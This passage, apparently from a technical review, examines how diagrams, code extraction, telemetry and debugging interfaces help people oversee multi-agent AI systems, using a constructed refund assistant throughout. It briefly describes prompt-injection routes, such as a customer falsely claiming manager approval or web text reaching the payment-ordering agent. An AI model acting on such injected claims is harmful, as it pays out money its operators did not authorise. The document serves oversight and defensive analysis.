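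The refund assistant's data flow diagram has only nine nodes, fewer than any graph in this experiment. A drawing of all the agents in a large company, with the tools and databases they share, could easily exceed 100. The thresholds are only a rough guide, though, because the experiment's graphs were computer-generated and automatically laid out, while engineers label and group their boxes. The task was also slightly different, because it required finding the shortest route. A security assessor checking whether a customer's words can reach a payment needs to find only one route of any length, which is easier if a route exists. If none exists, the assessor has to rule out every possible route.

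C4's levels keep each drawing small, but a route from the customer to the payment may span several drawings that the reviewer has to piece together. Another option is a matrix, a table with a row and a column for every component. Yoghourdjian and colleagues cite earlier research in which matrices worked better than node-link graphs for many tasks on dense networks, but not for finding a path.

### An experiment with data flow diagrams

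Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, tested 24 master's students from a software security course in Hamburg. The students analysed two open-source applications made of microservices, which are small programs that run separately and call one another. Each student analysed one application with a data flow diagram and the other without one, a week apart. The researchers randomly assigned students to have the diagram first or second.

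In both conditions, the students had the source code and a short written description. In the diagram condition, they also had a diagram of a type that software can extract from code, with traceability links and labels for ports, technologies and security mechanisms. The students answered six questions worth a total of nine points.

| Question | Maximum | Without diagram | With diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
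| Which port does the gateway (the entry point for requests) use? | 1 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Which code library implements the gateway? | 1 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| To which services does a given service connect? | 2 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| Are these connections encrypted? | 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| Do all the business services check that requests are authorised? | 2 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| Which service handles authorisation? | 1 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
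| All six | 9 | 4.79 | 6.75 |

For the port question, Schneider and colleagues report only a 33% increase, so the two scores in the table were calculated from the totals. The overall difference of 41% is statistically significant (p = 0.0025). The researchers used a test for two separate groups although the same students were in both conditions, but this mistake usually makes a real difference harder to detect. Students were more accurate with the diagram but took about as long (35 minutes, compared with 34 without it).

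The two questions about connections account for 70% of the gain. The average score doubled on the question of where a service connects, which was the only question with a significant difference when taken alone. A student answering it from the code of the first application had to recognise a direct call and two kinds of registration with other services, all of which look different. With the diagram, the student found one box and followed its arrows, as Larkin and Simon would predict. The diagram helped least when the answer was easy to find without it. The service that handles authorisation had "auth" in its name, so most students found it with or without the diagram.

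The benefit may not have come from the drawing itself, because whoever made the diagram had already extracted the relevant facts from the code. A plain table of services, connections and security mechanisms might have helped just as much. On Larkin and Simon's account, a drawing should be better than such a table for answering questions about connections, but have little advantage for looking up a port number. The experiment had no table condition, so it cannot separate the benefit of the drawing from the benefit of having someone else read the code first.

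Schneider and colleagues also mention earlier experiments with diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of notations for software. The diagrams improved comprehension of the code in some experiments but not in others. In one experiment that found no improvement, the researchers attributed the result to diagrams that dated from the first stage of the project and had little connection to the code. This suggests that a diagram of the system as designed may help less than a diagram of the system as deployed.

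### Did the traceability links help?

Students also had to support each answer by pointing to a place in the code. Those with the diagram gave more correct answers but did not justify them any better. The average evidence score was 2.71 out of 9 with the diagram and 3.08 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.52).

Schneider and colleagues nevertheless report that traceability links improved the correctness of evidence by 315%, to roughly four times the score. This figure comes from a different comparison, within the diagram condition, between students who said they had used the links in at least four of the six tasks and those who had used them less often. Students chose whether to use the links. Those who did may have been more careful, or better at reading code, and would then have given better evidence anyway. The links were also the answer key for scoring the evidence.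 The researchers checked other evidence by hand and accepted it if it supported the answer, but a student who copied a link was certain to match the key.

A link to the right line of code plausibly helps people cite that line, but to estimate how much, the researchers would have had to give the links to a randomly chosen half of the students.

Schneider and colleagues identified three open challenges from the experiment. Some students did not understand the diagram at first or did not know what certain labels meant. Others found the links awkward to follow and wanted to click on them in the drawing. The third, which the researchers consider the hardest, is that the diagrams cannot show that something is absent. A missing encryption label can mean that somebody looked for encryption and found none, or that nobody looked.

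The ambiguity did little harm in this experiment. None of the connections in the encryption question was encrypted, and students with the diagram were more likely to say so, presumably because they saw no label. Evidence scores on this question were close to zero in both conditions, since there is no line of code to cite for a feature that doesn't exist. The short boxology drawing of the constructed refund assistant has the same ambiguity about the €100 limit. A drafter could resolve it by writing "no limit check found" next to the payment order, with the date and the version of the code.

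### Do readers agree on what a drawing means?

The students in Hamburg had attended a lecture that covered data flow diagrams, but drawings of AI systems often follow no shared notation, and even specialists disagree about those that don't. For *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems*, Marshall, Freitas and Jay (2020) interviewed twelve people who work on AI, from doctoral students to data scientists in industry. They showed them six neural network diagrams from recent conference papers. Neural networks process data in successive layers.

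Diagrams often show the data in a layer as a row of circles. Ten interviewees commented on whether the number of circles meant anything. Two took it literally, and one of them insisted that four circles mean four. Four thought the number was arbitrary, three said they were unsure or would have to check the text, and one leaned towards arbitrary but also wanted to check. Interviewees also disagreed on more basic matters, with one praising a diagram's clear arrows and another complaining that the same diagram had no direction.

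Participants also differed in what they wanted from a diagram. When Marshall and colleagues asked them to pick the tasks for which diagrams mattered most and to say which of the six examples they liked, the participants agreed only slightly (Fleiss' kappa was 0.12 for the tasks and 0.09 for the preferences).

The interviews are better evidence of disagreement than of error. The researchers did not check whether anyone read the diagrams correctly, and they left out the papers' text, which would have settled some of the questions. But two reviewers who read the same diagram differently can't both be right, and in an audit they may not find out that they disagree.

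A consistent notation helps somewhat. Bäuerle, van Onzenoodt and Ropinski (2019) built Net2Vis, a program that draws neural networks from their code according to fixed rules. They tested it on 16 beginners who had just finished a one-week course. Each beginner saw nine well-known networks, both as drawn by Net2Vis and in the figure from the network's original paper, and answered eight factual questions about each drawing, such as how many layers of a certain type the network has. They answered 75.2% of the questions correctly with Net2Vis and 70.3% with the original figures.

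Most of the advantage came from two questions. When asked how many times the network reduces the resolution of an image, participants were right 74% of the time with Net2Vis and 51% with the original figures. Net2Vis draws each layer that reduces resolution as a trapezoid that is taller on the left than on the right, so the reader only has to count these shapes. When asked how often the network increases the number of features it computes at each point, participants were right 52% of the time with Net2Vis and 38% with the original figures. The paper's t value for this second result is too small for its p value, but the reported effect size fits the p value, so the t value is probably a misprint. There was no significant difference on the other six questions.

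The Net2Vis study shows that readers get more out of a diagram when they can see the answer in its shape. For the refund assistant, this would be a reason to use different arrows for refunds that need approval and refunds that don't, instead of explaining the difference in a footnote. Net2Vis's designers ran the study themselves. Everyone in it had a diagram, so it doesn't show that a diagram is better than none.

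### One merged drawing or two separate ones

Reviewers often have two drawings to compare, such as one of the designed structure and one of the deployed structure. Merging them and marking the differences might help. Daun, Brings and Weyer (2017) tested this idea in *On the Impact of the Model-Based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews*, using message sequence charts from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. These charts show the order of messages between a system and its surroundings. Each task presented two conflicting versions of the system's behaviour, either in separate charts or in one merged chart with the differences marked. Participants read statements of what the system should do and decided whether each was true of one version, the other, both or neither.

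The researchers analyzed results from 36 of the 41 students, excluding those who finished all 34 statements in under five minutes. Students got 74.9% of decisions right with both the merged chart and separate charts. When the two versions differed in fewer than five places, students needed 38 seconds per correct decision with the merged chart and 68 seconds with separate ones. When there were more than nine differences, the merged chart did not save time. Students did the tasks online over five days, so the times may include interruptions.

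Accuracy depended more on the number of differences between the versions than on the format. It was about 81% when the versions differed little and 69% when they differed a lot. These charts describe behaviour, so the result may not carry over exactly to drawings of structure. Still, a reviewer with two nearly identical drawings of the refund assistant has some reason to merge them, if only to save time. If the drawings differ almost everywhere, the reviewer's time is probably better spent fixing the documents first.

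### How far this applies to AI systems

None of these experiments tested a diagram of a deployed AI system. Schneider et al. used conventional software, while Marshall et al. and Bäuerle et al. used drawings of neural networks from research papers. The case for using structural diagrams to oversee multi-component AI systems therefore depends on how closely reviewers' questions resemble those in the experiments.

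Some questions about the refund assistant are very similar to those in the Hamburg study. "Which components can send an order to the payment tool?" is nearly the same as the question on which scores doubled. "Does the payment tool check the €100 limit?" resembles the question about authorisation checks, on which the diagram helped less. The refund assistant consists largely of ordinary programs and databases. For those parts, the Hamburg result is reasonable evidence that an annotated data flow diagram would help reviewers, at least those with little experience. Experienced security assessors may gain less, because they already recognise the relevant patterns in code.

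The experiment gives little guidance on learned components, because all six of its questions had answers in the code. The code doesn't specify what the agent will do when a customer claims that a manager has approved €400, so no traceability link could lead a reviewer to the answer. A diagram can show that the customer's message reaches the agent and that the agent can order payments, which is a good reason to test that case, but it can't show what the agent will do.

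The diagrams in Hamburg were also accurate, or close to it. The researchers derived the answer key partly from the diagrams and then checked it against technical documentation, so a student who trusted the diagram would have scored well. Schneider and colleagues suggest that students may have used the code to verify what they saw in the diagram, but the reported figures suggest this was uncommon. Out of a possible 144 answers in the diagram condition, students reported using the source code for 55, and for 34 of those they used neither the diagram nor the links. For the other 21, they combined the code with the diagram or the links, although some students may also have looked at code by following a link. The same trust in an outdated diagram of the refund assistant would produce wrong answers, but the experiment did not measure how many.

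*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) describes a planned experiment whose task is closer to what a safety assessor does. Participants judge whether proposed security threats are valid, with or without a data flow diagram and with or without help from a language model. The paper reports the design and a pilot with 41 students, ahead of a main study with practitioners, so it has no findings on usefulness yet.

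For AI systems, a convincing test would give reviewers a working system like the refund assistant and randomly assign them a diagram, a table with the same facts, or neither. Some questions should be impossible to answer from the diagram, to test whether reviewers notice. Some diagrams should contain a deliberate mistake, such as showing a limit check on connection 6 that the deployed code does not have.

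## How can a reviewer check that the diagram matches the deployed system?

To find out whether a diagram is outdated, a reviewer needs a second description taken from the system itself, for example from its code or logs. Comparing the two is fairly easy, and software engineers have had a method for it since 1995. Getting a good second description is harder because every source leaves out some connections.

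### Reflexion models

As Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan observe in *Software Reflexion Models* (1995), engineers' box-and-arrow sketches are almost always inaccurate. Their method keeps the sketch and marks where it is wrong:

1. The engineer draws the expected structure.
2. A tool extracts the actual structure, for example a list of which function calls which.
3. The engineer writes a map that assigns the items in this list to boxes in the drawing.
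4. A program compares the two and sorts the connections into three groups.

Let D be the set of connections drawn in the diagram and A the set found in the deployed system. Connections that are both drawn and found are convergences (D ∩ A), those found but not drawn are divergences (A \ D), and those drawn but not found are absences (D \ A).

In the main example, a developer who knew how Unix systems usually manage memory wanted to understand NetBSD, an unfamiliar Unix system with about 250,000 lines of code. The extracted structure had more than 15,000 function calls, but the map needed only seven lines, because one line can cover many files. One line, for example, assigned every function in a file with "pager" in its name to the box "Pager". The comparison showed calls from the file system to the pager that the developer hadn't drawn. He looked up those calls and worked out that the file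 system had optimisations that relied on information from the pager. He did several rounds of drawing and comparing in an hour, not counting the time spent extracting the structure.

An engineer at Microsoft later used the method on Excel for four weeks, with a map of almost 1,000 entries. Only one system in the paper matched its drawing completely, a 6,000-line subsystem that an industrial partner checked against its design documents. These are user reports without a comparison group, so they show that the method works on large programs, but not that it finds more errors than careful reading would.

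### The refund assistant compared with its drawing

Murphy's later summary, *The Software Reflexion Model Technique*, notes that the actual structure can come from the code or from a running system. In the made-up refund assistant example, suppose the reviewer collects two weeks of logs from all the shop's programs to compare with the nine drawn connections. The map assigns each program name and network address in the logs to one of the seven components. It assigns both the scaffolding and the vendor's model to the agent's box.

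The first comparison produces false alarms because the logs record which program called which, while the arrows in the shop's diagram show which way the data moves. The agent calls the policy index and gets passages back, so the log produces an arrow from agent to index, while connection 3 in the diagram runs from index to agent. The comparison program counts this as one absence and one divergence. Murphy and colleagues warn that their method does not account for what the arrows mean, and that the engineer has to make sure the two sets are comparable. The reviewer reverses the affected arrows and runs the comparison again.

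The second comparison looks too good, with eight matches, one absence and no divergences. Two programs in the logs have no box in the drawing, so the map doesn't cover them and the method drops their calls. In the compiler example in Murphy's summary, the finished comparison covers only 3,704 of about 8,000 extracted calls. A reviewer therefore has to ask for the list of omitted items. Here, the reviewer finds the two programs on that list, gives each a box, and runs the comparison a third time.

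| Result | Connections |
|---|---|
| Drawn and observed | 1 to 7, and 9 |
| Observed but not drawn | Web-search tool to agent; overnight retry job to payment tool |
| Drawn but not observed | 8, approver to payment tool |

Somebody added the web-search tool after the shop drew its diagram. Text from any website can now enter the agent's prompt, so customers are no longer the only outsiders who might influence a payment.

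The retry job is a script that resends failed payment orders from a file every night, whatever the amount, without involving the approver. It is a third route to the payment tool, which the diagram doesn't show. It may be harmless if the file contains only orders that the approver has already accepted or that need no approval, so the reviewer has to find out which programs write to that file.

The evidence for connection 8 is ambiguous. The agent passed larger refunds to the approver during the two weeks, but no payment order came from the approver. The approver may have refused every request, the connection may be broken, or accepted refunds may go into the retry job's file and reach the payment tool at night. The reviewer could look for the code that sends the order, then accept a €300 refund in a test copy of the system and watch what happens.

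A reviewer who samples more conversations is less likely to miss a working connection. Suppose one conversation in 200 leads to an accepted refund above €100. The chance of seeing none in 300 conversations is 0.995^300, or about 22%. In 1,000 conversations it is below 1%. As a rule of thumb, a reviewer who hasn't seen a connection in n conversations can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n use it. This assumes that the conversations are independent and similar to one another. For example, a job that runs only on the first of the month won't appear in even a large sample of logs from the middle of the month.

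### Extraction from code

Code doesn't depend on what happened to run in a given fortnight. In *Automatic Extraction of Security-Rich Dataflow Diagrams for Microservice Applications written in Java*, Schneider and Scandariato (2023) present Code2DFD, a program that draws a data flow diagram from an application's source code. It treats the code as text and searches it in three ways:

- It reads build and configuration files, which name the services and some of their connections.
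- It looks for keywords with a fixed meaning. In a widely used Java framework, for example, the keyword "@FeignClient" marks a call to another service and is followed by that service's name.
- It follows names that programmers made up. To find where an application encodes passwords, it searches for the library's standard encoder, notes that the programmer called it "encoder", and then searches for places that use "encoder".

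Code2DFD stores a traceability link from each diagram item to the file and line it came from, but the Hamburg experiment by Schneider and colleagues did not establish how much such links help reviewers.

The researchers compared Code2DFD's output with diagrams they had made by hand. In ten applications they had not used during development, it found all 70 services and 152 of the 181 flows between components, and drew seven wrong flows. An arrow in an extracted diagram is therefore very likely to be real, but about one real flow in six has no arrow. Code2DFD did worse on one of the two applications from the Hamburg experiment, missing 11 of 29 flows. It sometimes found the right pair of components but drew the arrow backwards, the same error that caused the false alarms in the refund assistant. All the applications were small or medium-sized, because the researchers had to draw each one by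 hand.

Agents need a different kind of extraction because developers often build them with frameworks, which are code libraries for connecting models, prompts and tools. A developer gives an agent a tool by adding the tool's name to a list, and the framework makes the call. Software that traces only ordinary function calls misses this connection between agent and tool. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents an extraction program with rules for 143 constructs of this kind in five frameworks. The program draws agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and controls such as a required approval, with separate arrows for what belongs to an agent, what the agent can call and how data can flow. It draws every permitted connection it recognises, including ones that may never be used, because the code doesn't determine which tools a model will call.

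AgentFlow analysed 59 of 60 sampled open-source projects and found a median of 17 items and 28 connections per project. An earlier tool, Agent-Wiz, found a median of 4 items and no connections. Another, Agentic Radar, found a median of 2.5 items and 2 connections, and failed on 29 projects. These counts don't measure accuracy, because a tool that draws every possible connection will have a higher count even if many of the connections are wrong. Two of the researchers inspected AgentFlow's graphs for errors, but the paper reports no error rates.

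There is better evidence on using the graphs to find routes by which text in a prompt could reach a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands. Wang and colleagues searched 5,399 projects with AgentFlow and found such routes in 238. They checked 100 reports by hand and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In another 25, the route existed but the tool was less dangerous than AgentFlow had rated it, for example because it could only read files. So 98 of the 100 reported routes were in the code. The researchers also checked 100 agents with powerful tools for which AgentFlow had reported nothing, and found nine missed risks. The causes included custom-built orchestration and tools attached while the program runs.

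Other tools from 2026 extract graphs for narrower purposes. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) mentions several, such as AgentProof, which checks workflow structure, and AgentRaft, which looks for tools that expose too much data. The paper's own method looks for loops in which an agent can repeat a costly action without an effective limit. Handschuh and colleagues could not draw this kind of limit in boxology.

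All these tools analyse only the code they receive. In the constructed example, the retry job's script is in a different repository from the assistant's code, so a tool run only on the assistant's repository would miss it.

### Configuration, registries and bills of materials

Some connections are set outside the main code. In the refund assistant, an employee added the web-search tool by typing its address into a configuration file. Other systems look up their models or tools in a registry, a shared list that staff can edit without changing the program.

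The *System Architecture Overview* of AI4DRPM, a system for analysing provisions of EU law, has separate diagrams for the present system and the planned one. This is good practice because a reviewer won't mistake a planned connection for a missing one. Both diagrams show a model registry as one box. The accompanying list of components includes a program that discovers classifiers in the registry and on the local file system. A reviewer has to look in both places to learn which classifiers are available, but neither diagram shows the file system.

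Configuration files can also mislead a reviewer who reads nothing else. *λ_A* (2026) describes a program that looks for mistakes in agents' configuration files. Only 54% of its warnings were correct when it had just those files, compared with at least 96% when it could also search the accompanying Python code. Many of the supposed mistakes were definitions that seemed to be missing but were in another file. For CrewAI, a framework in which developers define the tools in Python, the share of correct warnings rose from 5% to 100%.

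An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a system's models, data and software. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists the packages in a program. Companies use that list, for instance, to find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects them. A reviewer can use the AI version to check which parts exist. It is less useful for checking the diagram's arrows, because many current tools list few or no connections between parts.

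Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow and three inventory tools on 100 projects. Trusera's tool listed 3,615 items, mostly models and software packages, but no agents, tools or connections. Cisco's listed 141 items and 22 connections. AgentFlow listed 2,295 items and 1,008 connections but failed on two projects. The researchers designed the comparison around the kinds of item AgentFlow was built to find, and these figures, too, are counts rather than error rates. Still, a reviewer can't check a diagram's arrows against a list without connections, however complete the list is.

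### Telemetry from the running system

Telemetry, the data that programs send out about their own operation, can reveal connections that nobody wrote down if someone has set up the recording. *CATMA* (Cao, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) compared diagrams of the code of four microservice applications with the applications' network logs. Six components or connections appeared only in the logs, and 54 appeared only in the diagrams.

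CATMA marks the two kinds of mismatch in different colours and suggests possible causes. If a connection appears only in the logs, an outside library may be making the call, or a programmer may have left a test entry point open. If a connection appears only in the diagram, a service may be misconfigured so that other services can't find it. For connections found only in the diagram, CATMA also shows the line of code that should have run. Cao and colleagues don't report how many of the 54 were faults, and some may be parts of the applications that nobody used during the recording. A reviewer who compares code with logs should expect many mismatches of this kind and will need a way to sort through them.

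Network logs show that two programs communicated, but not which agent used which tool. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, has conventions for recording this. Each operation is recorded as a span, which has a start and an end. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines operations such as creating an agent, invoking an agent, running a tool and retrieving documents. A span can include the agent's name and version, the model that the program requested and the model that produced the response. A reviewer can count which agents ran which tools across many runs and draw the observed structure, whereas a run view shows the trace of a single run.

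These records have gaps that affect the comparison. Programs record the text of prompts and messages only if the operator switches this on, so the refund assistant's telemetry could show that the agent searched the web but not what it found. The field for the model's provider contains the recording software's best guess, and OpenTelemetry warns that it may be wrong if requests pass through an intermediary. A diagram based on that field could show order records going to the wrong company.

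The conventions are also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in five successive releases, including a new name for the provider field and new records for retrieval and for whole workflows. OpenTelemetry says existing recording software should by default keep the version of the conventions it already uses, so two components of one system may label the same thing differently. The conventions have since moved to their own repository, where, according to TrueFoundry, which sells infrastructure for AI applications, they still have "Development" status. A reviewer who merges telemetry from several components should check which version each one uses.

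No single source would have found all three mismatches in the constructed refund assistant.

| Source | Web-search tool | Overnight retry job | Connection 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's code | Missed, because its address is in a configuration file | Missed, because the script is in another repository | Found, if the code for it exists |
| Configuration files | Found | Found only if the reviewer includes the server's schedule of jobs | Not shown |
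| AI bill of materials | Perhaps listed, but without its connection | Probably missed | Not shown |
| The agent's telemetry | Found | Missed, because no agent takes part | Not shown |
| The payment tool's log | Not shown | Found | Not observed in these two weeks |

A reviewer with little time could start with the log of the component that can do the most damage. The payment tool's log lists everything that has sent the tool a payment order, including any senders that are not agents or are missing from the diagram.

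### Structures that change during a run

For many agents, a correct diagram can become wrong even if nobody changes the agent's code or configuration, which seldom happens in ordinary software. A program can connect to an outside tool server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for giving agents access to tools, and get a list of the tools the server offers. The company that runs the server can add a tool at any time. In an example program that Wang and colleagues analyse, the code for an email tool contains a label, the address of such a server, and a rule that every email needs approval. The code that sends the email is on the server, where the reviewer can't inspect it.

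An orchestrator can also create subordinate agents during a run, as the lead agent in Claude Research does, so the number of boxes in the diagram can change from run to run. Telemetry captures these changes only partly. OpenTelemetry has a record for agent creation, but that record is meant mainly for agents that run on a remote service. An agent that starts inside the same program may appear in the telemetry only when another component invokes it, and without a name if the developer didn't give it one.

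Reviewers can still draw such systems if they treat each drawing as a record of a specific period. Each type of subordinate agent can have one box, labelled with the lowest and highest number of those agents seen in a run. Each arrow can have a count, as in Murphy and colleagues' drawings. A caption for the refund assistant might read: "Observed 1 to 14 September 2026, 4,200 conversations, scaffolding version 3.2, tool list fetched on 1 September." A reviewer could then make a second drawing for the next fortnight and compare the two using the reflexion method to see which connections are new.

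A diagram can miss connections that should not exist, even if it gives a date and a sampling period. If it has no arrow between two agents, readers will assume that the agents can't communicate. Suppose the shop in the constructed example runs 100 copies of its agent at once, one for each customer, and intends them to be isolated. If every copy can read from and write to the same temporary folder on the server, text from one customer's conversation can reach another customer's agent.

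A diagram of the intended structure would show 100 agents with no arrows between them, but a single shared folder could connect all 4,950 possible pairs. A reviewer who checked only the drawn connections could confirm them all without discovering the folder.

For this reason, a reviewer should also list the connections that must not exist and search the logs for them. In the refund assistant, only the scaffolding and the approver should send orders to the payment tool. The shop can enforce this rule by making the tool refuse and report orders from any other program. The retry job would then have failed on its first night, and someone would have had to decide whether it belonged in the diagram.

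## How can an interface show what happened in a single run?

A diagram of the observed structure combines thousands of conversations, so a reviewer who wants to know why one customer got a refund needs a run view of that customer's trace. Every run view leaves out some of what the programs recorded. A few let the reviewer change a message and run the agents again from that point.

### How programs record a run

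OpenTelemetry's *Traces* describes a trace as a set of spans that share a trace ID. Each span also has its own ID and the ID of its parent, the larger operation it is part of. The root span, which covers the whole run, has no parent. Software assembles the trace by collecting the spans with the same trace ID and placing each one under its parent. The spans can come from different programs on different machines, as long as each program passes the IDs to the next.

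OpenTelemetry's agent spans also have fields for the random seed and for a conversation ID, which connects the messages of one conversation. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a model call produces either a response or a request for a tool. A separate span records the tool's run, so a reviewer can distinguish a payment the model requested from one the payment tool carried out.

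Here is a short trace from the constructed refund assistant. A customer wants to return an €80 kettle. A week earlier, the shop shortened its return period from 30 days to 14, but nobody updated the policy index. The shop has turned on message text recording.

| Span | Parent | Seconds | Operation | Recorded text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 0.0–9.6 | Handle the message | "I don't want this kettle any more. Your manager agreed to a refund." |
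| B | A | 0.1–0.3 | Classify the message | Refund request |
| C | A | 0.3–9.5 | Run the agent | |
| D | C | 0.4–2.0 | Call the model | Request for the return rules and the order |
| E | C | 2.0–2.4 | Search the policy index | "Customers can return goods within 30 days." |
| F | C | 2.0–5.1 | Read the order database | Kettle, €80, delivered 20 days ago |
| G | C | 5.1–7.4 | Call the model | Request for a refund of €80 |
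| H | C | 7.4–8.2 | Run the payment tool | €80 sent |
| I | H | 7.9–8.1 | Record the payment | Refund added to the order |
| J | C | 8.2–9.4 | Call the model | Reply to the customer |

The refund is wrong, because the kettle arrived 20 days ago and the limit is now 14. But every span in this trace has the status "Unset", which in OpenTelemetry's format means that the operation finished without an error. The status covers technical failures, such as a server that doesn't respond, so it doesn't show that the policy index returned an outdated rule.

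Some refunds take more than one trace. If the kettle had cost €300, the agent's run would have ended after it passed the request to the approver, and the payment might have followed the next day in a new trace. OpenTelemetry has links that connect a span in one trace to a span in another, but they are optional. The overnight retry job from the previous section would need such a link. Without it, a reviewer would find the conversation and the payment in separate traces, with no recorded connection between them.

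### Five displays of the same trace

A run view can present these ten spans in several ways.

| Display | What it keeps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| List | Every step and its text, in order of starting time | Which steps overlap and which are part of others |
| Timeline | How long each step took, and that the two lookups ran at the same time | Most of the text |
| Tree | That recording the payment was part of running the payment tool | Duration, and which step used another's result |
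| Action graph | That the policy passage and the order record went into the second model call | Exact times, and most of the text |
| Layered summary | The gist: "checked eligibility, paid €80, replied" | The original wording, unless the reviewer opens the lowest layer |

A fault that is obvious in one display can be invisible in another. In OpenTelemetry's example of a trace, a greeting operation ends four hours after the operation it is part of. This is almost certainly a typing error, since the other two operations in the example last less than a millisecond. A reader of a tree wouldn't notice the error, but on a timeline, one bar would be millions of times longer than the others.

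The tree and the action graph look alike, but their lines mean different things. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* defines a trace as a graph whose edges are parent-child relationships. In the refund trace, the policy search and the second model call are both children of the agent's run, so no edge connects them. To draw an arrow from the passage to the refund request, software has to work out that the passage was in the prompt for the second model call. Even then, the arrow shows only that the model received the passage. The customer's claim about a manager was in the same prompt, and the model may have relied on that instead.

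To find the mistake in this trace, a reviewer must open the policy search, read "30 days" and know that the limit has changed. A run view can make the first two steps quicker, but it can help with the third only if someone has recorded when the passage was last updated or has connected the view to the current rules.

### AGDebugger: change a message and run again

A trace of ten spans is easy to read in any format, but real agent traces are often much longer. In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built multi-agent systems. One task could produce from 50 to more than 100 messages, which the developers saved in a single text file and read afterwards. Typically the agents made a sensible plan, carried out the first few steps and then got stuck. To test a fix, the developers had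 to restart the run and wait for it to reach the same point.

Epperson and colleagues built AGDebugger to avoid this. It works with agents that communicate by sending messages through a central queue:

1. Before an agent handles a message, AGDebugger saves the state of all the agents as a checkpoint.
2. The message then appears in a message history, with its sender, recipient and time.
3. The reviewer can pause the run, step through it one message at a time, or send a new message to one agent or to all of them.
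4. The reviewer can also go back to an earlier message and either edit it or leave it as it was. AGDebugger restores the checkpoint for that message, puts the message back in the queue and lets the agents continue.
5. The new continuation becomes a separate session, and the old one stays available for comparison.

An overview beside the history shows each session as a column of small rectangles, one per message, with the latest at the bottom. Colours show each message's type, sender or recipient. When the reviewer resets the run, a new column appears to the right. A short horizontal line marks where it forks, and the messages above the line are faint because both sessions share them. The reviewer can see at a glance, for example, whether a different agent took over after an edit, and can click a rectangle to read its message.

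AGDebugger's checkpoints are approximate. For an agent that browses the web, AGDebugger saves the page's address and scroll position, but not the state of the programs running on the page or the remote site. It also can't reverse actions in the outside world, such as sending an email. If a reviewer reset the constructed refund run to the second model call and the agent paid again, the customer would receive another €80. To prevent this, the shop would have to connect the replay to a test version of the payment tool.

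The researchers tested AGDebugger in a two-part study with 14 people at Microsoft. The study used two failed runs by a team of five agents: an orchestrator, a programmer, an agent that runs code, one that reads files and one that browses the web. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. One task was to find how many times a certain baseball player went to bat in 1977, and the agents exchanged 71 messages before giving a wrong answer. The other was to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart, and took 90 messages. Each log contained more than 6,000 words.

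In the first part, six participants looked for the errors in both runs, with 15 minutes for each. They used AGDebugger for one run and a version without resets or the overview for the other. They knew the correct answers. For the baseball question, they found that the browsing agent had misread a table, that the orchestrator's instructions had left out steps such as sorting the table, and that the agents tended to fall back on a famous player from that team. Epperson and colleagues judged the descriptions of errors equally good in both conditions. They don't report scores, and with six participants only a large difference would have been noticeable.

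The extra features didn't improve the descriptions, probably because participants spent about 10 of the 15 minutes reading before they edited anything. Five of the six still preferred the full version, mainly because it let them edit messages.

In the second part, eight other participants received one of the two runs and a list of the errors that the first group had found. They had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the correct answer, and two of them succeeded. The eight made 24 edits in total. Fourteen made an instruction more specific, for example by telling the browsing agent to sort a table and report the first row. Five simplified an instruction and five changed the plan. These categories overlap somewhat. The researchers counted one of the two successful edits as a simplification, although it also told the agents to sort the table first.

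Both successful participants had edited messages near the start of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that later edits have less effect because the model also receives all the earlier messages and may follow those instead. One participant ended up writing an instruction in capital letters. Others asked the browsing agent to visit three websites before replying, but that agent can carry out only one action per instruction, which they couldn't have learned from the message history.

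Participants rated the ability to go back and edit at 4.9 out of 5, the highest of any feature. The success rate was only two in eight, but several participants said they valued what they learned from failed attempts, which may explain the high rating. An edit that works once may have worked by luck, since a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. The researchers recommend repeating each edit several times. It is harder to say whether a replay can prove what caused a failure. Unlike these participants, reviewers of the refund assistant would not be given the correct answer or a list of errors in advance.

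### DiLLS: summaries in three layers

If reading takes two-thirds of the time, shortening the text might help more than letting people edit messages. Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, interviewed eight developers. All eight found it tiring to piece together what their agents had done, and some took notes to reconstruct the plan. DiLLS summarises a run for developers in three layers taken from Activity Theory, an account of human behaviour. In this theory, an activity serves a broad motive, its actions have specific goals, and operations are the routine steps that carry out an action.

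| Layer | What DiLLS shows | In the constructed refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Each plan and its actions, with the agents involved, a status (completed, failed or not started) and marks for progress or lack of it | Check eligibility: completed. Pay: completed. Reply: completed. |
| Action | The operations in one action, each with a type and a short result | Searched the policy index and found the return rule. Read the order and found the delivery date. |
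| Operation | The original log entry | The passage with the 30-day limit |

The activity layer is a table. If the agents abandoned a plan, a warning sign appears between the old plan and the new one, and developers can hover over it to read why the old plan failed. Clicking a progress mark opens the action layer at that point, and clicking there opens the log. Developers can also filter by keyword or agent, for example to compare everything the browsing agent did under different plans.

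Only the bottom layer comes straight from the record. DiLLS fills the upper two by prompting the system with questions about its own work, such as whether it is making progress and why it has changed its plan. A language model also summarises the purpose and result of each operation afterwards. Sheng and colleagues adapted the prompts from Magentic-One, the team of five agents that Epperson and colleagues also used. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a plan, and DiLLS is designed for systems of this kind. The refund assistant has no orchestrator, so a model would have to infer the actions from the log.

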